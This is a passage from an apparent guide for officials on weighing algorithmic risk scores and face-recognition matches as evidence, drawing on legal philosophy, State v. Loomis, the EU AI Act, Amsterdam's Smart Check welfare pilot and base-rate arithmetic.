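Thomson uses a lottery to explain why the causal connection matters even if it doesn't raise the probability. Bert holds five of the 100 tickets, so Alfred believes, with good reason, that Bert will lose. But if Alfred tells him "I know you will lose" and Bert throws his tickets away, Alfred has wronged him even if the tickets turn out to be worthless. People who invite others to rely on their word need some guarantee that they are right, and the more the other person could lose, the surer they should be that they have it. A jury's verdict carries a penalty, so the standard for jurors is very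 high.

Enoch and colleagues offer a different test, called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive when the person would probably not hold it if it were false. If another company's bus had caused the injury, the eyewitness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still own 70% of the buses. If John had bought a ticket, the court would still convict him on the attendance figures.

They don't think courts should give up accuracy for sensitivity. They ask readers to choose a legal system for their own children from two options, one with better grounds for its convictions and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second. They object to bare statistics because of incentives. If a court will convict John whether or not he pays, the threat of punishment gives him no reason to buy a ticket.

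Some predictive models do better on these tests than others. Douglas County's child welfare score uses nothing from the current report. It would be the same if the caller had invented the allegation, so it is not sensitive evidence that the allegation is true. The score does slightly better on Thomson's test, since some of the recorded facts, such as a parent's addiction, might help to cause the harm. A sepsis model that uses temperature and blood pressure does better on both tests, because infection changes those readings. A face match can also do well, since the suspect's own face would explain the resemblance, although a large database may also contain a lookalike. An official can apply the sensitivity test to any tool by asking whether the score would have been different if the conclusion were false.

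### The case for using statistics

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer rejects a sharp distinction between statistical and individual evidence, arguing that all evidence depends on generalisations. For example, a court trusts an eyewitness because people who see something clearly in good light usually describe it correctly. On this view, testimony from a witness who is right 70% of the time is as statistical as a 70% market share, though less obviously.

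Ignoring good statistics also causes errors. Suppose there are 100 accidents like the one in the bus example, 70 of them caused by Blue Bus. A court that rejects every claim against the company wrongly turns away 70 injured people, while a court that upholds every claim wrongly holds the company liable 30 times. An official who ignores an informative score can also make more errors, because the alternative is usually someone's impression of the case, and there is evidence that models can predict better than judges.

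Schauer is right that all evidence relies on generalisation, but a count of errors does not show who bears them. If the court always rules against Blue Bus, the company pays for all 100 accidents and its competitors pay for none, so the competitors have less reason to drive carefully. Likewise, a risk score built on a family's past will count against that family at every new referral, whether or not the new allegation is true.

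*Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) accepts Schauer's point but still draws a useful distinction between profiles and case-specific evidence. Evidence is case-specific if it helps to show that the defendant committed a particular crime at a particular time and place, whereas a profile can show at most that the defendant committed a certain type of crime. A score might correctly indicate that a man is likely to commit burglary without helping much to decide whether he broke into a particular house last Tuesday. This is probably the most practical version of the argument for officials, because they can treat a score as evidence while being clear about what it is evidence of.

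### How predictable are people's lives?

A forecast would come closer to proof if models could predict people's lives almost perfectly. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, described by Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues (2020) in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*. It used a long-running survey of American families with children born around 2000. The organisers gave 160 research teams nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. The teams also received six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them for the other half.

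The organisers scored the predictions with a version of R²:

R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors ÷ the squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average, and 1 means they are perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for the family's material hardship and the child's school grades, but only about 0.05 for eviction, a parent's layoff, a parent's job training and the child's perseverance. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, which suggests that choosing a different algorithm would not have helped much.

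A model with a low R² can still be useful, especially for predicting rare events. Suppose a model correctly identifies the 5% of families who have a 30% risk of eviction, while the rest have a 5% risk. Its R² would be only about 0.05, but a charity with limited funds would find it valuable. The charity would still be wrong to conclude that a particular flagged family would be evicted, since 70% of the flagged families would not be.

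For *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock, Clampet-Lundquist and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from the same survey to find out why predictions were wrong. They divided prediction error into two parts. Learning error arises because a model has too few examples to find the best possible rule, and more examples can reduce it. The rest would remain even with the best rule, because the survey missed or mismeasured something important, or because something important happened after the survey. Better surveys can fix the omissions and mismeasurement, but they cannot capture later events.

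*Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on Danish registers of health, work and income. The model is a transformer, the design behind language models, and it processes life events like words in a text. It predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years with about 78% accuracy, in a test group where half of them died. That is far better than chance, but far fewer than half of people in this age range die within four years. If the model correctly identified 78% of those who died and 78% of those who survived in a population where 3% die, only about 10% of the people it predicted would die would actually do so.

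*The "Book of Life" Approach* (Verhagen, Stroebl, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to turn Dutch population registers into written life stories that a language model can read. It does not yet test how well such models predict.

The Catalan prison study is a more recent test that used official records. Singh and Castillo's simple scoring models had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of about 70%, as did CatBoost, a more complex method that combines many decision trees. The improvement over RisCanvi's 55% came from better training data, not a more complex method. Future models may well do better still, but for now an official should expect many seemingly certain forecasts about individuals to be wrong.

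### Probability and legal standards

American law uses different standards of proof for different decisions. In a 1982 survey, the law professor C. M. A. McCauliff asked federal judges to express each standard as a probability. The table shows their approximate average answers, except for the civil standard, which courts commonly define as more likely than not.

| Standard | Typical use | Approximate probability |
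|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief police stop | 30% |
| Probable cause | An arrest or a search warrant | 45% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | A civil judgment | Over 50% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Detention before trial as a danger to others | 75% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | 90% |

A score above one of these figures does not automatically meet the standard, because the kind of evidence also matters. For a stop, the police need specific facts they can explain. For a search or an arrest, those facts must concern the particular person. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a warrant to search a bar and its bartender, and the Supreme Court ruled that this did not entitle them to search a customer who happened to be there. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), by contrast, the Court allowed the arrest of all three men in a car where police had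 found cocaine, although possibly only one of them was guilty. Courts therefore sometimes accept an inference from being in a small group, but the group in *Pringle* was defined by its connection to a particular crime.

Relying on a very high probability alone can lead to results that most people would reject. Thomson imagines two men who independently shoot at a third. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills the victim, so there is a 95% chance that it came from Tice's gun. Thomson cites a survey in which over two-thirds of judges put proof beyond reasonable doubt at 95% or less. By that standard, a court could convict Tice of murder on the pellet count alone.

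Some critics of numerical standards say it would be absurd to convict at 95% and acquit at 94%. *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* replies that almost any standard has a sharp cutoff somewhere, and that a number just makes the cutoff visible. This seems right, so the better objection to convicting Tice is about the type of evidence.

Courts also distinguish between admitting evidence and finding it sufficient. *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence* (Grimm, Grossman and Cormack, 2021), by a federal judge and two computer scientists, advises courts to check a tool's validity (whether it measures or predicts accurately) and reliability (whether it does so consistently in similar circumstances) before admitting its output. Even if a tool passes both checks, its output may not be enough evidence for a verdict.

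Some decisions are explicitly about risk. Spanish law requires a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future behaviour as release approaches. American judges can detain defendants before trial if there is clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would reasonably protect the public. A risk score is relevant to both decisions. But a judge who finds a defendant dangerous has found only that the risk is too high, not that the defendant would commit a crime if released.

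### *State v. Loomis*

The leading American case on risk scores at sentencing began with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin, in 2013. Eric Loomis denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS risk scores. The judge told him that the assessment had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

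Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, he had not received an individualized sentence, and the tool took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in 2016. It held that Loomis could see his own answers and scores, that outside studies had tested the tool, and that taking sex into account made the predictions more accurate.

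On the second argument, the court agreed that making a score the determinative factor in a sentence would be a problem. It allowed judges to consider scores alongside other evidence and found that Loomis's judge had independent reasons for the sentence. It also ruled that in future cases judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain which other factors support the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must warn in writing, among other things, that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk individual.

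That warning describes the problem accurately, and it contradicts what the trial judge told Loomis. The ruling is weaker on what judges should do about it. The court seems to have had in mind a score that adds a little weight without being decisive. Nobody can check from outside whether a score was used that way, was unnecessary because the other factors already justified the sentence, or was decisive because they did not. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) doubted that the warnings would make judges more sceptical, partly because they don't explain how serious the criticisms of the tools are.

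### The European ban on predicting crime from a profile

The European Union has gone further than Wisconsin for some tools. Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans the sale or use of AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of these characteristics, and links the ban to the presumption of innocence.

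The word "solely" limits the ban considerably. The article also exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Police may therefore use software to help analyse the evidence against a suspect whom a witness saw at the scene, but not to pick out a future burglar from a list of residents on the basis of age, debts and address. This is close to the distinction between profiles and case-specific evidence.

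The ban covers only predictions about whether a person will commit a crime. It generally doesn't cover forecasts of which streets will have burglaries, sepsis alerts, or predictions that a defendant will miss a hearing (unless missing it is itself a crime). The preamble also excludes tools that use suspicious transactions to look for fraud by companies, or known smuggling routes to help customs officers find drugs. A tool that used only personal characteristics to predict who will commit benefit fraud might be covered, since fraud is a crime.

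Tools that predict reoffending are usually legal, because they also draw on facts such as past convictions. The EU AI Act classes them as high-risk, so they must meet requirements for accuracy and robustness. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that providers of high-risk systems must also report how well their systems perform for specific individuals, and suggests measuring how much a person's prediction changes when developers retrain the model. If regulators accept this reading, a parole board could learn that equally good models give different predictions for a particular prisoner.

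### What further inquiry can settle

Further inquiry can change the probability of a forecast event, but it cannot prove in advance that the event will happen. A judge may learn that a defendant has bought a one-way ticket abroad, or that the defendant's mother will drive him to court. The judge may also correct the facts behind the forecast, such as an arrest that belongs on someone else's record. But even a defendant with a ticket may turn up for the hearing. A single outcome does not show whether the forecast was good, since a 20% risk is compatible with either result, so the forecast can be judged only by the results of many similar ones.

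An official can often check whether a classification or an identity match is correct. If software flags a benefit claim as fraudulent because the claimant seems to have a second job, the employer's payroll can show whether the job exists. If a face search returns a man's photograph, travel records may show that he was in another country on the day in question. With such evidence, the official no longer needs the score to justify the conclusion. If the evidence no longer exists, perhaps because someone has deleted the video, the match remains a probability, however high its score.

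Child protection involves questions about both the future and the present. An investigator cannot confirm Allegheny's forecast that a child will be removed from home by visiting the family, but can find out whether there is food in the house today and whether the child is injured. Unlike the score, those findings are evidence about this child's present condition.

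## Checking that the prediction applies to the case

A model with good overall results can still give a misleading score in a particular case. An official should first check what the model predicts, because an otherwise sound score is of little use if it predicts the wrong outcome. The official should then check the facts about the person, the evidence that the model works for similar people, and how earlier decisions affected the data.

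### What the model predicts

The official should ask which recorded event the developers trained the model to predict, and over what period. The answer is usually in the technical report or the vendor's manual, and it may not match the label on the screen. For example, a court may call a score the "risk of reoffending" when the model predicts a new arrest.

An arrest is an imperfect proxy for crime. An offence leads to an arrest only if someone notices it and the police act on it, and the police sometimes arrest innocent people. Suppose two men carry drugs equally often, but one lives on a street that police patrol every night. The police are more likely to arrest him, so even a model that predicted arrests perfectly would give him a higher score. The problem is probably smaller for robbery, which victims often report, than for drug possession, which police mostly discover by searching people.

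The best-known study of a misleading proxy comes from health care. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing help and appointments, and the industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

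The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, perhaps because Black patients had more trouble getting care or less trust in doctors. The score predicted spending accurately for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged about $35,500 for Black patients and $34,100 for white patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the model would therefore have passed a conventional validity test.

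Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the gap in health would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The group selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for less of all spending (12.1% against 16.5%) but more of the chronic illness.

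Doctors did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, close to the 18.3% expected from random selection among patients with similar scores. A doctor who knows that a score predicts spending can separately assess how ill the patient is, especially if the patient has had difficulty getting care.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to test a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced this measure of bias by 84%. They planned to include the change in a later version of the product. In October 2019, GovTech reported, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group to show that its product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes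 a method for comparing possible proxies, which its developers tested on the same problem with 1,024 patients. An agency could use such a method before choosing a proxy.

### Whether the facts about this person are right

The official should next ask for the values the model used for this person and the date of each, then compare them with the original records and the person's own account. A wrong score may look just like a right one. Screeners in Allegheny County worked for a time with some scores that the software had miscalculated.

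Common errors in a person's data include a record that belongs to someone with the same name, an old address, and a single event that appears twice. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) describes Smart Check, the city's welfare model, which used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. If a clerk had entered one address twice with different spellings, the model could have counted a move that never happened.

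Missing information is harder to spot, because software may treat a blank as a "no". *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) examined a model that used patients' family history, which was under-reported to different degrees in different racial groups. A version that ignored race underestimated the risk to Black participants. Adding race raised Black participants' share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. A doctor with a single patient can check whether a blank family history means that no relative was ill or that nobody asked.

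An official with little time should first check the inputs that raised the score most. Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each input contributed. If an input is wrong, someone should correct it and rerun the model. The official should set the score aside until then, because a small correction can move a person across a threshold.

### Whether the model works for people like this, here and now

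The official needs a validation study, which compares a model's predictions with what happened to people it was not trained on. Liu and colleagues warn that vendors' performance figures often do not hold in a new setting, because developers usually build a model for a different population or task. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, did much worse in outside tests than in its developer's own.

A model can also work for a country as a whole but not for some groups within it. SCORE2 estimates Europeans' ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and its developers calibrated it to average risk in four regions. According to *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025), Dutch studies found that it performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin, and recommended that doctors supplement it with clinical judgement for these patients. The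 validation report should therefore give separate results for the main groups the agency serves, along with the number of people in each, because a result based on 30 people provides little evidence.

Even a model that has passed a good local test can become less accurate over time, a problem known as drift. The population may change, as when a factory closes and people who have never claimed benefits start to apply. The link between the inputs and the outcome may also change. If a court starts sending text reminders, defendants with a given score may miss fewer hearings than before, and the model will overestimate their risk.

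Changes in recording practice can have the same effect even when people's lives don't change. Allegheny's tool, for example, counts recent referrals about a child. If the hotline began to log three calls about one incident as three referrals instead of one, some families' scores could rise even though their children were in no more danger.

The official should therefore ask both when the last test was done and what has changed since then in the law, the forms, the software and the instructions to staff. A study from last year may be out of date if the agency replaced its computer system last month, though even a two-year-old study may still be useful if little has changed. Colleagues who enter the data are good people to ask, since they may notice a change before the developers do.

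### Whether earlier decisions have distorted the data

A feedback loop occurs when predictions influence what officials do, and the results of their actions become the data for later predictions. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month, but the police send twice as many patrols to the first. They record 40 offences there and 20 in the second. A model trained on these records would predict twice as much crime in the first district, and if the police divided their patrols in the same proportion, next month's records would look the same. If they sent every spare patrol to the top-ranked district, the gap in recorded offences would grow. Either way, the police could not tell from the records that the districts have equal amounts of crime.

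Successful interventions can distort the data in the opposite direction. If nurses always treat patients with a particular warning sign quickly and most of them recover, a model trained on the outcomes may give that sign too little weight. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out the possibility that the care programme had changed patients' health enough to affect their comparison.

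The official can compare the dates of earlier alerts with the dates of entries in the case file. If an alert led to an investigation that found nothing, that investigation should not count as a further reason for suspicion. The official should also ask how the agency chose the cases in the training data, since a model trained only on people staff investigated may reproduce the staff's mistakes.

An agency can reduce the problem by checking some cases at random, whatever their scores, and using the results to test the model. A few people will then face a check by chance, which is easier to justify for a paperwork review than for a home visit.

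### Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

Amsterdam tried hard to build a fair model, and its records show in unusual detail what went wrong. The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019, the year a national scandal over childcare benefits came to light. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles, and officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

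In Amsterdam, caseworkers screened welfare applications and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit applicants' homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted an algorithm called Smart Check to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and find more of the applications with errors, and expected to save €2.4 million a year.

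Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out two weaknesses in the training data. The label "investigation worthy" depended partly on staff's subjective judgement, and more than half of the training cases had this label, although the normal process flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

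A council of benefit recipients and their advocates opposed the project. In March 2022 it told the city to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that using so much personal data to find them was disproportionate. The city removed some variables, including age, in response to the council's criticisms, but continued the project.

For the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and asked experts to re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured bias by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. This share was 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones, and almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for people with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged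 women and Dutch nationals more often.

The city tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the cases not worth investigating, it did the reverse. In tests, most of the difference by nationality disappeared. But the city had not tried to correct other biases, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown.

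In 2023 the city used the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, an employee checked each flagged application before a full investigation began. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one. Bias had also returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

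The threshold was probably too low, because the model had learned from data in which far more people deserved investigation. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags. It is not clear why the bias reversed. The new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, or the reversal may be partly due to chance, since there were fairly few wrong flags in each group among the 1,600 applications.

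The city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. It is hard to say which account is right about performance, because Lighthouse Reports worked from totals the city supplied, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. The journalists' accounts also conflict on whether caseworkers screened the same applications alongside the model, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

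The city ended the pilot because it could not show that the model did not discriminate. Staff wanted about 12 more months to test it, but Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, argued that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

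Stopping Smart Check was reasonable given such weak evidence of benefit, but it did not make the process fair. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on it, told the reporters that the city had in effect chosen to return to a process with its own biases. The city has promised a report on bias among caseworkers, but by 2025 had postponed it several times.

### Why error rates differ between groups

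Amsterdam tried to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It could instead have tried to make flags equally reliable in every group, or to give honest applicants in every group the same chance of a wrong flag. When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can meet both of these alternative standards and also have the same sensitivity in each group.

Suppose a model scores 1,000 applications from each of two groups. Group A has 400 applications with serious errors, and group B has 200. The model identifies 70% of these applications in each group. The table gives two possible results for group B.

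| | Group A | Group B, with A's error rates | Group B, with A's predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 280 | 140 | 140 |
| Wrong flags | 120 | 160 | 60 |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 47% | 70% |
| Honest applicants with a wrong flag | 20% | 20% | 7.5% |

The conflict follows from the definitions:

False positive rate = sensitivity × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − positive predictive value) ÷ positive predictive value]

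If a model has the same sensitivity and positive predictive value in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rate must be higher in the group with the higher base rate, unless the model produces no false positives or no true positives.

Smart Check's first version had this problem. Figures from Lighthouse Reports imply that the city labelled about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones as deserving investigation. By those labels, the model was right about 67% of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged and 60% of the Dutch. But among applicants with nothing to investigate, it flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. If staff had been too quick to label non-Dutch applications as suspicious, then fewer than 67% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants were correct.

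With equal error rates, as in the table's middle column, 60% of all flags are correct, but fewer than half of the flags in group B are. An official who applied the 60% figure to a flagged applicant from group B would therefore be overconfident.

If flags are equally reliable in both groups, the official has no reason to trust one group's flags less. Honest people in group A still face more unnecessary investigations, but the official cannot fix that by being lenient in one case. The agency can reduce the burden by improving the model, changing the threshold or making investigations less intrusive. Officials need legal advice before they use race or nationality to interpret a score, because discrimination law may forbid it.

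### Documents the decision-maker should be able to see

| Document | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Description of the prediction | The recorded outcome, the period it covers, and the decision the developers built the model to support |
| Input sheet for this person | Every value the model used, with its source and date, and any missing values |
| Local validation report | The date and place of the test, the number of people, calibration, and the positive predictive value at the current threshold |
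| Results by group | Base rates, predictive values and error rates for the main groups the agency serves |
| Training data record | How the agency chose the cases, who decided the outcomes, and how earlier alerts or interventions may have affected them |
| Change log | New versions of the model, new thresholds, known faults, and changes in law or recording practice since the last test |
| Results in live use | How many alerts staff acted on, what they found, and how this compares with decisions made without the model |

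The Algorithm Register shows that an agency can publish some of this. Its entry for Smart Check lists the data sources, the impact assessments and the steps at which staff review a case, but it contains no error rates. The version last changed in September 2025, two years after the pilot ended, still included the claim that the model was fairer and more effective than staff. Officials should therefore ask for dated results as well as a description.

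Without the description or the input sheet, an official cannot tell what the score predicts or whether it was based on the right facts, and should not use it against the person. Without a relevant validation report, the score should not count towards a decision to detain someone, remove a child or stop a benefit, though it may still help staff decide which files to read first. A gap in the other documents is a reason to delay using the score if it concerns a problem that could change the decision, such as a new recording system or a high error rate in the person's group. These limits also apply when a vendor withholds a document as a trade secret, because the official still lacks the information.

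An official who sets aside a prediction may still need to act on other grounds. A screener who sets aside a risk score, for example, still has to deal with a report that a child is injured. A nurse should check on a patient after a sepsis alert even if the hospital has never tested the model, because a quick check carries little risk.

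## Corroborating a prediction before acting on it

Even a prediction that fits the case gives only a probability, which may be too low to justify the intervention the official is considering. Corroborating evidence can raise that probability by an amount that depends on how much more often such evidence appears when the prediction is right than when it is wrong.

### How much independent evidence adds

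In the earlier example of a benefits agency, a fraud model flagged 80 fraudulent claimants and 495 honest ones, so 14% of its alerts were correct. Suppose an investigator then asks employers for payroll records, which the model did not use. The records show undeclared wages for half of the fraudulent claimants and for 5% of the honest ones, because their employers confused them with someone else. That makes 40 fraudulent claimants and about 25 honest ones, so a flagged claimant whose records show undeclared wages has about a 62% chance of being fraudulent.

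The odds method gives the same answer. After the alert, the odds of fraud are 16 to 99. The payroll finding is ten times as likely if the claimant is committing fraud as if they are not, so the odds become 160 to 99, a probability of 62%.

A clean payroll record should lower the probability of fraud. Half of the fraudulent claimants have one, compared with 95% of the honest ones, so the odds roughly halve and the probability falls from 14% to 8%. An investigator who counts only the checks that support the alert will overestimate the probability of fraud.

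The general rule is:

Odds after the evidence = odds after the alert × (share of correct alerts with this evidence ÷ share of false alerts with this evidence)

Independence matters because both shares are for people the model has flagged. Suppose the model tends to flag people who have had many short jobs, and employers often muddle those people's records. Undeclared wages might then appear for 25% of the honest people it flags instead of 5%. The ratio would fall from 10 to 2, and the probability would rise only to 24%. If the model instead flags only people with at least three addresses on file, and the investigator cites those addresses as further evidence, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 14%, because every flagged person has them, honest or not.

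A second piece of evidence must also be independent of the first. Another finding with a ratio of 10 would raise the probability from 62% to 94%. But a payslip from the same employer would add much less, because one clerical error could affect both documents.

Officials rarely know these ratios, but they can ask how often an innocent person with the same alert would show the same evidence. Even a rough answer will often expose a weak case.

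### Evidence that only looks independent

In child protection, the most common mistake in corroborating a prediction is probably to rely on the family's history. A worker in Allegheny County who cites a family's recent referrals to support a high score counts them twice, because the score already includes them. A teacher's observations from this week would be better evidence.

Other people's opinions can have the same problem. A supervisor who sees the score before reading the file may just repeat it. Agreement from a second model trained on the same records is also weak support, since the Catalan prison models described earlier made largely the same mistakes.

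Evidence supporting a prediction adds little if the official would probably have found equally convincing evidence against a different, innocent person, had the software picked out that person instead. A common way of confirming a face recognition match fails this test.

### What a face search returns

The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed for Robert Dillon, a Florida man, explains how facial recognition works. An operator uploads a probe image, which is a picture of an unknown person. The software converts the face into a template, a mathematical description of its features, and compares it with the template of every photograph in a database, giving each a similarity score. The operator receives a list of the most similar faces, which may contain dozens or even hundreds of people. The right person may be far down the list.

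Some systems show this score on a scale such as 0 to 1,000. Others show it as a percentage, which is easy to mistake for a probability. A "100% match" means only that the pair's score is at the top of the software's scale, perhaps after rounding. Identical twins might both get very high scores. To convert the score into a probability, police would also need to know how many innocent people score as highly and how likely it is that the culprit is in the database.

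The quality of the probe image matters too. Photographs in police databases usually show a well-lit face looking straight at the camera, while a still from a security camera may be dark, blurred or taken from above. The software can return a list of faces even for a poor image.

### The arithmetic of a large database

Suppose a system wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. If police search a database of photographs of 5 million people, they should expect about 50 false matches. If the culprit is in the database and the system finds them, there will be about 51 matches, each with on average about a 2% chance of being right. If the culprit is not in the database, all of the matches will be wrong.

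The top match may be more likely to be correct than the rest, but the score alone doesn't show how much more likely. The vendor could also truthfully say that the system rejects 99.999% of non-matching pairs, which sounds far more reassuring than 50 innocent matches.

Some databases are much larger. By 2022, a Florida system called FACES held over 38.5 million images, including driving licence photographs, and at least 196 police agencies could use it. At the same hypothetical error rate, a search would produce about 385 false matches, some of which would be different images of the same person.

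Real error rates vary with the software, the threshold and the image. A stricter threshold gives fewer false matches but misses more culprits. Suppose one comparison in 10 million produces a false match, so a search of 5 million people gives an average of 0.5 false matches. If there is a 50% chance that the culprit is in the database, and a 90% chance that the software finds them if they are, the average search also gives 0.45 correct matches. Only 47% of matches would then be correct, despite the low error rate.

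The same arithmetic explains why police value these searches. In the first example, the search cut 5 million possible suspects to 51. A detective whose only evidence is a video of a stranger may have no other way to begin, and simple checks can rule out most of the names, such as a man who was in prison that day or one who is much too tall. The alternatives also produce mistakes. If police show the picture on television and ask for calls, viewers will name people who merely look similar.

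A face recognition search can also be useful when police already have the right person. In 2018, police in Maryland arrested a man at the offices of the *Capital Gazette* newspaper, where he had killed five people. He would not cooperate, so they used face recognition to help establish his name. The evidence for his arrest came from the scene.

The publicly known cases are not enough to calculate how often face searches lead to wrongful arrests. Dillon's lawyers count 15 in the United States, but a rate would also require the total number of arrests that followed searches. Some innocent people may never learn that police used the software, so their cases would be missing from the count.

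A match with a 2% chance of being right needs a lot of corroboration. Independent evidence that is ten times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if they are innocent raises that chance to only 17%. To reach 45%, the average that judges in the earlier survey gave for probable cause, the evidence would have to be about 40 times as likely.

### Why a photo line-up can repeat the error

After a facial recognition search, police often show a witness the suspect's photograph among several others, known as fillers. The witness may well pick an innocent suspect, because the software chose that person for their resemblance to the culprit. The witness's choice is therefore not independent of the software's. The fillers add to the risk of error because police choose them to look like the suspect, so they probably look less like the culprit than the suspect does.

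Suppose a witness picks the real culprit 80% of the time and an innocent lookalike 60% of the time. The witness is then only 1.3 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one, so being picked raises a suspect's probability of guilt from 2% to less than 3%. A line-up is more informative if police found the suspect without relying on appearance, for example through the registration of a getaway car. An innocent car owner has no special resemblance to the culprit, so a witness might pick them only 10% of the time, and would be 8 times as likely to pick a guilty one. These figures are invented, but in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests that Dillon's lawyers list, a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. The ACLU (2024) also argued, in a brief in a Detroit woman's case, that an identification based only on a face search is inherently suggestive.

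An officer who compares the two pictures has the same problem, and people differ widely in how well they compare faces. In 2019, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks after an officer visually confirmed a false match. According to his complaint, Parks was miles from the crime and had an alibi that police could check, but he spent ten days in jail.

| Evidence found after a face match | Would it often turn up against an innocent lookalike? | What it adds |
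|---|---|---|
| A witness picks the matched photograph | Yes, because the software chose a similar face | Little |
| An officer compares the pictures and agrees | Yes, for the same reason | Little |
| Different software matches the same image | Often, because the resemblance may be real | Little |
| The suspect lives near the scene | Fairly often, if the database is local | A little, but living far away is a reason for doubt |
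| The suspect's bank card was used at the scene at the time | Rarely | A lot |
| The suspect's fingerprint is on a note the culprit handed over | Rarely | A great deal |

### *Osorio v. Kilmer*

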